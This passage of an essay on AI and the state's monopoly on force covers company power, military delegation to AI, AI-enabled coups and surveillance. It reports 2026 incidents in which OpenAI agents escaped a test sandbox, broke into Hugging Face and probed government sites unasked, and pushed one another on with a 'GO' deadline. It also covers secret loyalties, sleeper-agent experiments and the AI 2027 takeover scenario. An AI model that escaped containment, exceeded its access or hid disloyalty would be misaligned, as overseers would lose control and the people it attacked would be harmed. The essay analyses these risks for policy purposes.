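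How quickly a company grows may matter as much as how large it becomes. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests that a company could become a global hegemon if its annual revenue went from $10 billion to tens of trillions in under four years, but would be much less likely to become one if the same growth took ten. Reaching even $10 trillion, a thousandfold increase, would require revenue to grow more than fivefold every year for four years, or to double every year for ten. Ten years is long enough for a legislature to tax a company, break it up or pay for a competitor, but four might not be, given that California needed about two to pass a modest law on AI safety.

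Companies could also take over the work of government gradually, without any of them having a large lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a scenario in which the American government adapts too slowly. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial recognition, private arbitrators replace overloaded courts, and the federal government becomes little more than a set of contracts. After 2040, large corporations are as powerful as today's nation-states. The essay's model for this change is Uber, which helped cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. In 2018 New York limited the number of cars working for Uber and its competitors, and they had to comply, but the city would find it harder to limit a company that provided its police.

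At the current pace of AI progress, open-weight models may keep large companies in check, as Ball once hoped, because they trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by only six or seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart. If progress were ten times faster, however, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and open models would offer little protection against the leading company.

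### Selling every model that a company uses

To prevent private arsenals, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell every model they use internally to anyone who wants it. If a competitor could buy the leader's AI researchers as soon as the leader began using them, both companies would speed up together, and a three-month lead would remain three months instead of growing to thirty. The government could also buy the models and test its defences against them.

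A company could easily get round a loosely written rule by running a million copies itself while selling outsiders a few at a very high price, so the law would need to set terms on price and quantity. It would also need to override the clauses AI companies commonly use to forbid customers from building competing models with their products.

A duty to sell would also put the most dangerous models on the market. According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Withholding the models would protect the public from hackers and terrorists who might use them, but it would also give the companies the exclusive access that Cotra fears.

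A company could still comply with her rule by not using such a model. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills a reason for such caution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." On this reading, the rule would slow companies down, since none could use a model for its own research until the model was safe enough to sell. It would also keep the company from using that model for safety research and for repairing software, and it would not bind developers in other countries. A milder rule could require sale only to the government and to customers the government had vetted. Officials would then know which models the leading company had, though competitors outside the vetted group could still fall behind.

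### Training models to obey the law

Cotra would counter the double agents by requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. For instance, a company might require several people to approve each change to the training and keep a record that none of them can alter. These measures would also help against the private arsenal, because AI workers that obeyed the law would refuse to build illegal weapons.

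The law is an incomplete guide, however. A company sells its models in dozens of countries whose laws conflict. Legislatures have not written laws about weapons that don't exist yet. And a company can gain great power legally, by buying its competitors, funding politicians or letting the army's contract expire at a bad moment. A model that always obeyed the law would prevent its supplier from using it to commit crimes, but the state would still depend on the supplier as much as before.

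### Checking the companies

Cotra notes that someone outside the company would have to check that it followed either rule. Inspectors would need to see the training as well as test the finished model, because a developer could hide a loyalty well enough for the model to pass. METR's work at Anthropic shows how far such access now goes. METR saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen people, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold anything that could speed up other developers.

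This is a reasonable thing for a business to keep secret. Unfortunately, information that would help a competitor catch up would often also reveal how far ahead the company is. Ball suggests borrowing from bank supervision, in which inspectors see confidential information that the public does not. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. For Cotra's purposes, the evaluators would also have to be free to tell the government what they found.

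Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies precisely level, and she warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. A company with a three-month lead can spend two months checking a model and still be ahead, but a company level with two competitors falls behind if it stops for a week. If progress is ten times faster than usual, it loses the equivalent of ten weeks of ordinary progress in that week.

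Pachocki has proposed common limits on capability, which each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such limits could ease the conflict, because companies waiting at the same limit would not fall behind one another, and those further back could catch up. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures for this purpose. But each company would make the promise for itself, and a company about to move well ahead of the others would have the most to gain from breaking it.

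## AI systems that no one commands

A company's promise to stay within a capability limit offers little protection if the company can't control its models, and in 2026 several companies found that they sometimes couldn't. If companies lose control of their models, the AI systems themselves might control the use of force, with no executive, gang leader or general giving the orders.

The idea of a monopoly on force doesn't obviously allow for an AI rival that no one commands. Weber defined the state as a human community, and its rivals have been human too. They need followers, who may desert, and they fear prison or death, so a state can bribe, threaten or pardon them. Hobbes pointed out that even the strongest person has to fear the weakest. But any one person could do much less harm to a program running in twenty data centres at once. The program would still need chips, electricity and someone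 to maintain them, so a state would have to direct its threats at those.

An AI could attack a state from outside, using computers and money that it had earned or stolen. It would have to beat the state's defences, as a terrorist does. Alternatively, the state could put an AI in charge of its police, weapons or networks, and the AI could stop obeying. That would be closer to a mutiny, and the AI would already control the state's weapons. The incidents of 2026 are mainly evidence about attacks from outside.

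### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to do this. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

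The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The agents were only trying to do well on a test, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Of the test problems they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

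An OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the extent of the problem. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the break-in the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. It had not used its monitors of the models' reasoning on this test. It later found that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

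For anyone considering giving AI control of weapons, the way the agents treated one another is more worrying than the break-in. An army whose soldiers took orders from any stranger, or obeyed only some of the time, would be dangerous to its own side. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a swarm. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission to continue. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

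*OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access that summer to sites at the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Both agencies say that no private data was exposed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in the SEC case the agents collected freely available information and then posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do.

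Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, credits the discovery to Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI behaviour. He also reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a Transluce report, documents further activity by rogue agents. The agents probed sites belonging to the White House, the Department of War and several other federal and state bodies, and made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data in which agents obtained non-public information. OpenAI has not confirmed that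 the agents that targeted the Department of Education site were its own.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run, which was meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI announced the pause hours after the news about the government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that the company's incident report links the pause to the escape. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). Training resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet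 blocked* (2026)).

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. But all the OpenAI agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company could switch them off once it knew what they were doing.

### Agents without an owner

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects that last safeguard to disappear. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay he wrote after the break-in, he calls the Hugging Face agents rogue but not sovereign, because they didn't copy themselves or look for other computers to run on. He thinks sovereign agents are inevitable. Copies would run on many companies' computers, so nobody could shut them down, and the agents would pay their own bills. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues define such systems as ones that can sustain and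 extend their own operation economically without human involvement. Ball says he has met people, some with a lot of money, who intend to release swarms of them.

Running a large model costs money, which limits how far the agents could spread. Ball expects some to do online piecework and others to turn to crime. A state can't imprison a program, but he suggests giving every agent a permanent identity, so that authorities could freeze the assets of those that break the law and shut them out of legal business. He would let law-abiding agents trade, because a total ban would push them all into crime. These penalties could work as a substitute for prison, at least for agents that need legal income, but an agent that runs on stolen computers and lives off ransoms would have little to lose.

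Ball calls ownerless AI agents inevitable, which is a strong claim from an employee of a company that builds these systems, as one of his readers angrily pointed out. He argues that no rule or training method will bind every AI developer on Earth. That makes some ownerless agents likely, but it gives little indication of how many there will be or how capable they will be compared with the AI that governments use against them.

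### How a military could hand over command

An AI agent with no owner has to find its own resources, while one that runs an army gets them from the state. Competition between states could lead them to let AI run their armies.

Suppose that attacking drones reach a warship three minutes after its radar detects them, and that an officer needs five minutes to understand the situation and approve a response. A navy that insists on approval will lose the ship. It might then delegate in steps:

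1. The AI recommends targets and an officer approves each shot.
2. Officers can't keep up, so the AI fires unless somebody stops it.
3. The enemy's AI starts to change its plans within seconds, so the navy lets its own AI direct the whole fleet while admirals set the aims.
4. The navy stops training people to run a fleet by hand and buys ships with no room for a crew.

Nobody in this example decides to give up control of the fleet, but after the fourth step, the government would have no working navy if it switched off the AI. If the AI refuses an order, the government can't replace it as it would an admiral, because no one else can do the job.

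A government might see the danger and delegate anyway. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of defeat over the next decade if both sides keep people in charge or both delegate, a 20 per cent chance if only its rival delegates, and a 1 per cent chance if it alone delegates. Delegating also brings some risk that the AI will turn on its government. Adding the two risks together gives:

| This country | Its rival | Total risk if the AI is 2% likely to rebel | Total risk if the AI is 10% likely to rebel |
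|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | People decide | 5% | 5% |
| People decide | AI decides | 20% | 20% |
| AI decides | People decide | 3% | 11% |
| AI decides | AI decides | 7% | 15% |

If the risk of rebellion is 10 per cent, neither country wants to delegate command first, though each would follow the other. They can keep people in charge as long as each can see that the other is doing so. If the risk is 2 per cent, each is better off delegating whatever the other does, and both end up facing a 7 per cent risk instead of 5 per cent. These figures are invented. Governments would base their decisions on the risk they believe they face, so an AI that hid its disloyalty would make them more willing to hand over command.

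### The "AI 2027" scenario

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) take this process to its end in *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a forecast, though they stress that it is one of many possible futures. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4 that does most of the company's research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to Agent-4.

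Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and wins their trust. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and despite their discomfort, they let AI act without human approval. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, which supposedly serves everybody but really serves a compromise between the two AIs. By then people cannot win a fight against it, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of them.

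The story needs several things to be true:

- AI research speeds up about fiftyfold by September 2027. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was about twofold.
- Training gives the AI goals that its developers didn't intend, and they can't prove it in time.
- Hundreds of thousands of copies work together towards one aim.
- Fear of a competitor outweighs the warnings.
- Robot factories can double their output in about a year, so that the AIs no longer need human workers.
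- Rival AIs can make a bargain with each other and keep it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in their story. They also wrote a second ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which no single company dominates and two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

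The Hugging Face agents provide some evidence about the third assumption. They cooperated without permission, but they also got in one another's way, and some refused to join in. The bargain between rivals is more doubtful. Cotra also thinks that American and Chinese military AIs might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals, and she notes that similar training could give both an incentive to undermine human control. But each AI would have to rely on the other to keep the agreement, just as two governments would. In *AI 2027* they solve this by building a successor that reliably pursues the agreed goals. That requires them to know how to build such an AI, which their human developers did not. Two AIs that didn't know how might each do better by siding with their own government.

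### Ball's doubts about a violent takeover

Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the chance of an AI becoming an enemy of humanity was quite low, though not zero. He reasons that war uses up money, lives and time, and destroys more than it creates. In his experience, people and societies are at their smartest when they find arrangements that benefit both sides. He would therefore expect an AI that wanted resources, power and its own survival to seek power by creating enormous economic value. Outsiders might find it hard to tell this AI from one that did what its developers wanted. He suggests that AI might become something like "the market", which shapes history without anyone commanding it.

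He also doubts that armies will hand over command to AI. During his months in the White House he saw a military struggling to use current AI at all. Its equipment comes from many manufacturers and often can't exchange data. He worried that the military would end up adapting consumer chatbots to military work because it wasn't cooperating closely enough with the AI companies.

Ball is also doubtful because democratic leaders have little incentive to give control of the government to a machine. He sees human oversight of automated weapons as the most promising subject for international agreement. AI may become the better military planner, but he expects people to keep deciding whether to fight, what they want from a war and how to end it. He finds autocracies harder to predict.

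The commercial argument is the weaker part of this case. The East India Company was a business, and it conquered much of India when conquest became cheap and profitable. Trade is better than war for a party that needs what the other side produces and would suffer in a fight. An AI with robot factories and a large army might not need what humans produce or suffer much in a fight. In *AI 2027*, the AI behaves much as Ball predicts until 2030, gaining power through useful products and good advice, and uses force only when people are in its way. A long period of profitable cooperation would therefore not show whether Ball or *AI 2027* was right.

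In his later essay, Ball now expects some rogue agents to support themselves through crime and says a real loss of control is "entirely possible", but he still thinks human extinction is unlikely.

### What pressure from rivals could change

Ball's argument about slow armies draws on Washington in peacetime. Wiblin suggested to him that a military would face great pressure to delegate to AI once its competitors' AI could act much faster than human commanders. War has made armies move faster before, as when Ukraine quickly came to depend on Starlink.

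Old equipment would slow the handover to AI less than Ball suggests. A submarine built in the 1990s can keep its crew and controls while an AI ashore decides where it goes. Wiblin pointed out that a government could hand over the decisions without replacing the hardware. Ball agreed, but said doing so would be unwise without proper oversight and doubted that it would happen.

His political argument is stronger, because leaders do guard their power. But he also expects them to want "at least the illusion of human control", and they might have only the illusion. A general who approves every recommendation within ten seconds is still formally in command, but his ability to overrule the AI depends on having the time, information and staff to work out an alternative.

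### What the state would lose

The Hugging Face break-in and the visits to government websites affected only the state's authority, and only slightly. Agents attacked computers without anyone's permission, and a court could not punish anyone for ordering the attacks because no one had. But the state could still hold the company responsible, and Görgen reports that a legal group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. Agents without an owner would threaten the state's authority much more, because there would be no company to sue. They would threaten its superiority only if officials began to drop lawful orders for fear that the agents might retaliate.

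If a state handed its military over to AI, it would first lose its independence, at the point when its forces could no longer operate without the AI. If the AI then refused to obey, the state would also lose its superiority, because the strongest force in the territory would no longer be the state's. Its authority might survive both losses as a formality, as the Mughal emperor's did after Buxar. In *AI 2027*, leaders continue to act as leaders after they have lost all real power, and most people see nothing wrong.

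A government could test whether its forces can still operate without the AI by switching it off during exercises and making human crews take over. This would be a poor test of the AI's loyalty, because a disloyal system could obey every order until the last crews had retired.

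## How AI could make the state's own force dangerous

An AI army that obeyed every order could not mutiny, but it would be dangerous because it would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Premise 2 holds that a state needs a monopoly on force to protect its people. Critics can reply that people have been fairly safe from that monopoly only because the state needed so many of them to run it. If machines replaced the soldiers, police and clerks, a country's leaders would keep the monopoly without needing the people's cooperation. Given Rummel's figures on killings by governments, a policy that stopped terrorists and overly powerful companies could still leave people less safe.

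### How soldiers and police restrain a government

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two checks that exist because governments rule through human soldiers, police and intelligence officers. The first is that these people could overthrow a government, or stand aside while somebody else did, if it antagonised them too far or did too much harm to the part of the population they come from. The second is that they can refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

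Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ran into the first of these checks in December 1989. His army shot protesters for several days, then changed sides, and he was dead by Christmas night. Soldiers also resisted orders in South Korea. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Their commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, and he did not do it. Other soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting people. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited the citizens who resisted and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

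Both checks often fail. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced and imprisoned him, and in June other troops, some from distant provinces, killed hundreds of people at the least. Human soldiers and police also did the killing for most of the governments in Rummel's count. A ruler can get many such orders carried out by choosing units that will obey and punishing the first person who refuses.

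Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor. But the departures showed the country that something was wrong, and Nixon left office within ten months.

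### How automation weakens both checks

Robots have no relatives among the protesters, so a government that uses them can harm the population without antagonising its own forces. Whether a robot refuses an order depends on how it was trained. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make a state's forces much stronger through wider surveillance and autonomous military units. A state might then predict a protest and break it up before it put any pressure on the government, and people would lose revolution as a last resort.

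AI could make a plot to seize power easier to hide by reducing the number of people who must keep quiet. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI does most of their work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82 per cent. The true figures would differ, because plotters choose accomplices carefully and people influence one another, but a plot would still be easier to hide with fewer people.

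Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't restore the lost chance that some of the force will refuse an order. Each of 500 soldiers can follow their own conscience, but 500 copies of one model, given the same order in the same circumstances, will probably all do the same thing. The whole force would then either obey or refuse, depending largely on how people had trained the model.

A state depends on its population for taxes as well as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues extend Tilly's account of rulers who granted rights in return for taxes and military service. Today individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply roughly five sixths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from the profits of AI systems, and the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. The closest existing cases are rentier states, which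 live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. This suggests that a country's institutions can survive when the government stops depending on taxpayers, if they are strong before the new money arrives.

A similar change could happen inside government offices. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes them. An American president cannot supervise about two million civilian employees, so many of them use their own judgement. AI systems could carry out the president's wishes in every office at once, and none would resign in protest as Nixon's attorney general did.

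The state's own force could become dangerous without anyone planning it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments automate because rival states are doing it, because it saves money and because AI officials don't take bribes or build up their own followings. The results might look excellent for years, with less crime and better public services. These improvements would make it hard to see that citizens had lost their influence over the state, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent that loss.

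A ruler with AI-run forces would still depend on others, however. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of such forces, starts from the finding that rulers both need and fear the people who carry their weapons. AI gives the state more capacity but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The power to refuse would pass from several hundred thousand soldiers to a few suppliers, who might use it well or, as Cotra fears, use it to take control themselves.

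### What it costs to watch everyone

AI could replace people in surveillance well before it replaces them in armies, because surveillance takes software and existing cameras rather than robots. When East Germany collapsed, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The United States would need almost 1.9 million to match that ratio, any of whom might tell a newspaper about the surveillance.

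The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel works out what AI would charge for part of the job in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He puts the number of CCTV cameras in America at 100 million and assumes that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. A frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images, and a fairly good open model costs 10 cents per million tokens. The sum then goes as follows:

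| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Frames per camera per year | 3.15 million |
| Tokens per camera per year | 3.15 billion |
| Cost per camera per year | $315 |
| Cost for 100 million cameras | $31.5 billion |

Patel rounds this to $30 billion, or about $90 per resident, which is less than the $140 Bostrom allowed for his freedom tags. Patel says a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the bill to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He thinks that by 2030 it might cost the government less than remodelling the White House.

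Patel's estimate covers only the cost of processing the images with the model. Most of the cameras belong to shops and homes, so the government would also have to obtain the footage and pay to transmit and store it, and those costs won't necessarily fall tenfold a year. People or machines would then have to act on what the model found. But even ten times his estimate would be less than a third of what the United States spends on its military, so cost will not prevent this kind of surveillance.

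The law might, though Patel is pessimistic about that too. He says that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and that agencies can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. This is a little too strong, because in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for records that show where a mobile phone has been. But agencies have since bought similar location data from commercial brokers, which supports his larger point that the law leaves wide gaps, and that a shortage of staff to read the data used to protect people where the law didn't.

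A complete ban on such surveillance would also give up its benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the problems very fast AI progress could bring, points out that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup. But it would be unlikely to catch a president who was plotting a coup and controlled the surveillance.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

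The erosion Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone trying to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who seize it deliberately, in a report on AI-enabled coups published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation. They assume that AI will be plentiful and will beat the top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. On the forecast they use, the largest AI company could do about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion expert AI workers.

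The most open of their three routes is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state already has the right to command the armed forces, and can reasonably argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to put presidential directives first, with only a minimal check that they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. Even if the president has good intentions, someone has to decide what an AI should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, or when it has only the president's version of events.

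AI systems with secret loyalties would be the double agents that Cotra describes. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could plant such a loyalty once AI does the company's research. The executive would tell one generation of AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next. Each generation would pass it on, and eventually an army would buy a later generation that carries it. No human engineer would need to know, and auditors might miss the loyalty if their AI were weaker than the company's.

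Experiments support part of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior. Those models had a fixed response to a trigger, while Davidson and colleagues describe a much more capable AI that pursues its real master's interests flexibly in situations nobody foresaw. They say that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025.

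Officials with exclusive access to advanced AI could misuse it even if the AI itself isn't disloyal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models they haven't released, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next system and gradually turn it to their own purposes. Government officials could do the same if they demanded sole use of the best models on security grounds. They could have AI design weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or have it hack robots the army already owns. They could also ask it for advice, such as which weakness in the constitution to exploit and which commanders to replace.

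The night in Seoul might have gone differently if the president had had loyal AI. Davidson and colleagues describe a government that rushes robot soldiers into service because a rival is threatening it. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. Some years later, a president who is losing control of the legislature declares an emergency and sends the robots to seal the building. The president's lawyers call the order legal, the opposition disagrees, and no court has ruled. The robots obey at once, so legislators don't have the hours they need to meet and vote. The robots are a small part of the army, but past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other troops from intervening. A general strike fails because AI keeps the ministries and power stations running.

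This scenario requires robots that can do the work of infantry, and Ball's doubts about how fast armies change apply to it as much as to AI that turns on its owners. But Davidson and colleagues do not think an ambitious president would have to wait for such robots. AI in the civilian government could watch opponents, censor them and find grounds to prosecute them, until elections no longer threatened anyone in office.

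### The safeguards they propose

Davidson and colleagues ask developers to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that define how a model should behave, and to test whether the model follows them. They say AI that does AI research should refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security. Like Cotra, they want checks on training and controls that bind a company's own executives. They also want developers to share information and capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has the best AI to itself.

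For governments the main proposals are these:

- Government AI does not serve a party's interests.
- The armed forces buy AI from more than one provider.
- No single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.
- The legislature, as well as the executive, has technical staff who can oversee frontier AI projects.
- The state avoids putting AI development into one central project unless it has to in order to reduce other risks, and designs any such project to resist a coup.

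Buying AI from several providers follows an old practice. Rulers who feared their armies often set up a rival guard or militia so that no one commander could take the capital alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that this division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a country can stop a rogue force by switching to another supplier's AI, having a court shut down the data centre, or sending human troops. If all three need the defence minister's approval, the minister can block them all, so the country has only one safeguard. A government can check for this weakness by finding the smallest group of people who could block every means of recovery, and then keep changing the arrangements until that group is large and its members distrust one another.

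Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader bent on power could also abolish many of the rules. They answer that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that people often try to seize power only when they see an easy chance. This is plausible for opportunists but less so for a determined ruler with a majority in the legislature. Much therefore depends on when the limits are adopted. A president who doesn't yet know who will win the next election has a reason to support limits that would also bind a successor from the other party, but that reason disappears once one side expects to stay in office.

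### How likely a small group is to take control

Davidson and colleagues describe AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as very similar. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, for itself in a takeover and for a small group in a coup. Solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, would prevent a takeover but make AI a more reliable tool for a coup.

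*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would halve the estimate to about 12 per cent, then add any risk from cases where either assumption fails.

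Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. In the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus considers these less likely because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

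These estimates are one person's judgements. They combine direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses, and their ranges are wide. No past event is similar enough to check them against. The ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the percentages because anyone can examine the reason for it. A company has to defeat or capture the state before it can rule, while a head of government already has the army, the police and the tax office.

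The ranking also creates a problem for premise 4. The company-only routes rank low because the state can stop a company, so weakening the state would raise them. But powers that bring the president's office and the leading AI company closer together could make the alliance that nonplus fears more likely. A power held by a court, or by a regulator that answers to the legislature, would restrain the company with less of that risk.

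### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers a way to think about both dangers. It compares the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and sue. The result is despotism if the state is far stronger than society, but if it is far weaker, people live in fear of feuds and warlords or under the rigid customs that keep feuds in check. Liberty exists in a corridor between these extremes. Staying in it takes constant effort from both sides, because as the state becomes more capable, society has to become better at controlling it. In these terms, AI is dangerous when it greatly strengthens only one side.

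Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply the idea to AGI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state surveillance and control that no opposition can resist, or give private groups so much capability that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern. They focus particularly on officials' discretion. A benefits officer or a policeman now decides how strictly to apply a rule in each case, and automation moves that decision to whoever designs the system. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that governments can revise as they learn.

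The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how wide it is or where a country stands in it. Two people who accept the metaphor can still disagree about whether a new AI regulator would strengthen the state too much or just enough. Accepting it does mean rejecting the idea that liberty grows whenever the state shrinks. AI might also strengthen society as much as it strengthens the state, for example if citizens used it to read every government contract or fight every wrongful fine. Patel would like to believe in such a balance but doubts it, because he thinks that AI multiplies whatever power people already have and that the government is "already starting with a monopoly of violence".

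### Why a weak state also endangers liberty

Hammond's earlier essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, *AI and Leviathan*, describes a future in which surveillance spreads even though the American government is failing. Private cities scan every vehicle for contraband, record who is in it and test wastewater for engineered germs. Few people leave the city limits without guards, for fear of militias and drug gangs. As Hammond notes, private companies are not bound to respect rights in the way governments are. A resident who objects to the cameras can therefore leave but cannot appeal to a constitution. Elsewhere, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

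El Salvador took a more direct path from a weak state towards a despotic one, and did so without AI. For years its gangs taxed businesses and decided who could enter a neighbourhood. In March 2022 they killed 87 people in three days. The legislature suspended several constitutional rights for thirty days and then kept renewing the suspension. The police arrested more than 80,000 people, many on little evidence. The homicide rate fell to one of the lowest in the Americas. President Nayib Bukele won a second term in 2024 by a huge margin, although the constitution had long been read as forbidding re-election, and in 2025 his allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Frightened people gave up their legal protections willingly, and many felt freer afterwards because they could walk down the street safely.

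If AI makes attacks easier to carry out, the same demand could arise in richer countries. A democracy that failed to stop a wave of attacks might well elect someone who promised to, and that leader would have far better tools than Bukele had. Protecting people from private violence therefore also helps protect them from despotism, as long as the government can do it without despotic powers.

### Limits that would let premise 2 stand

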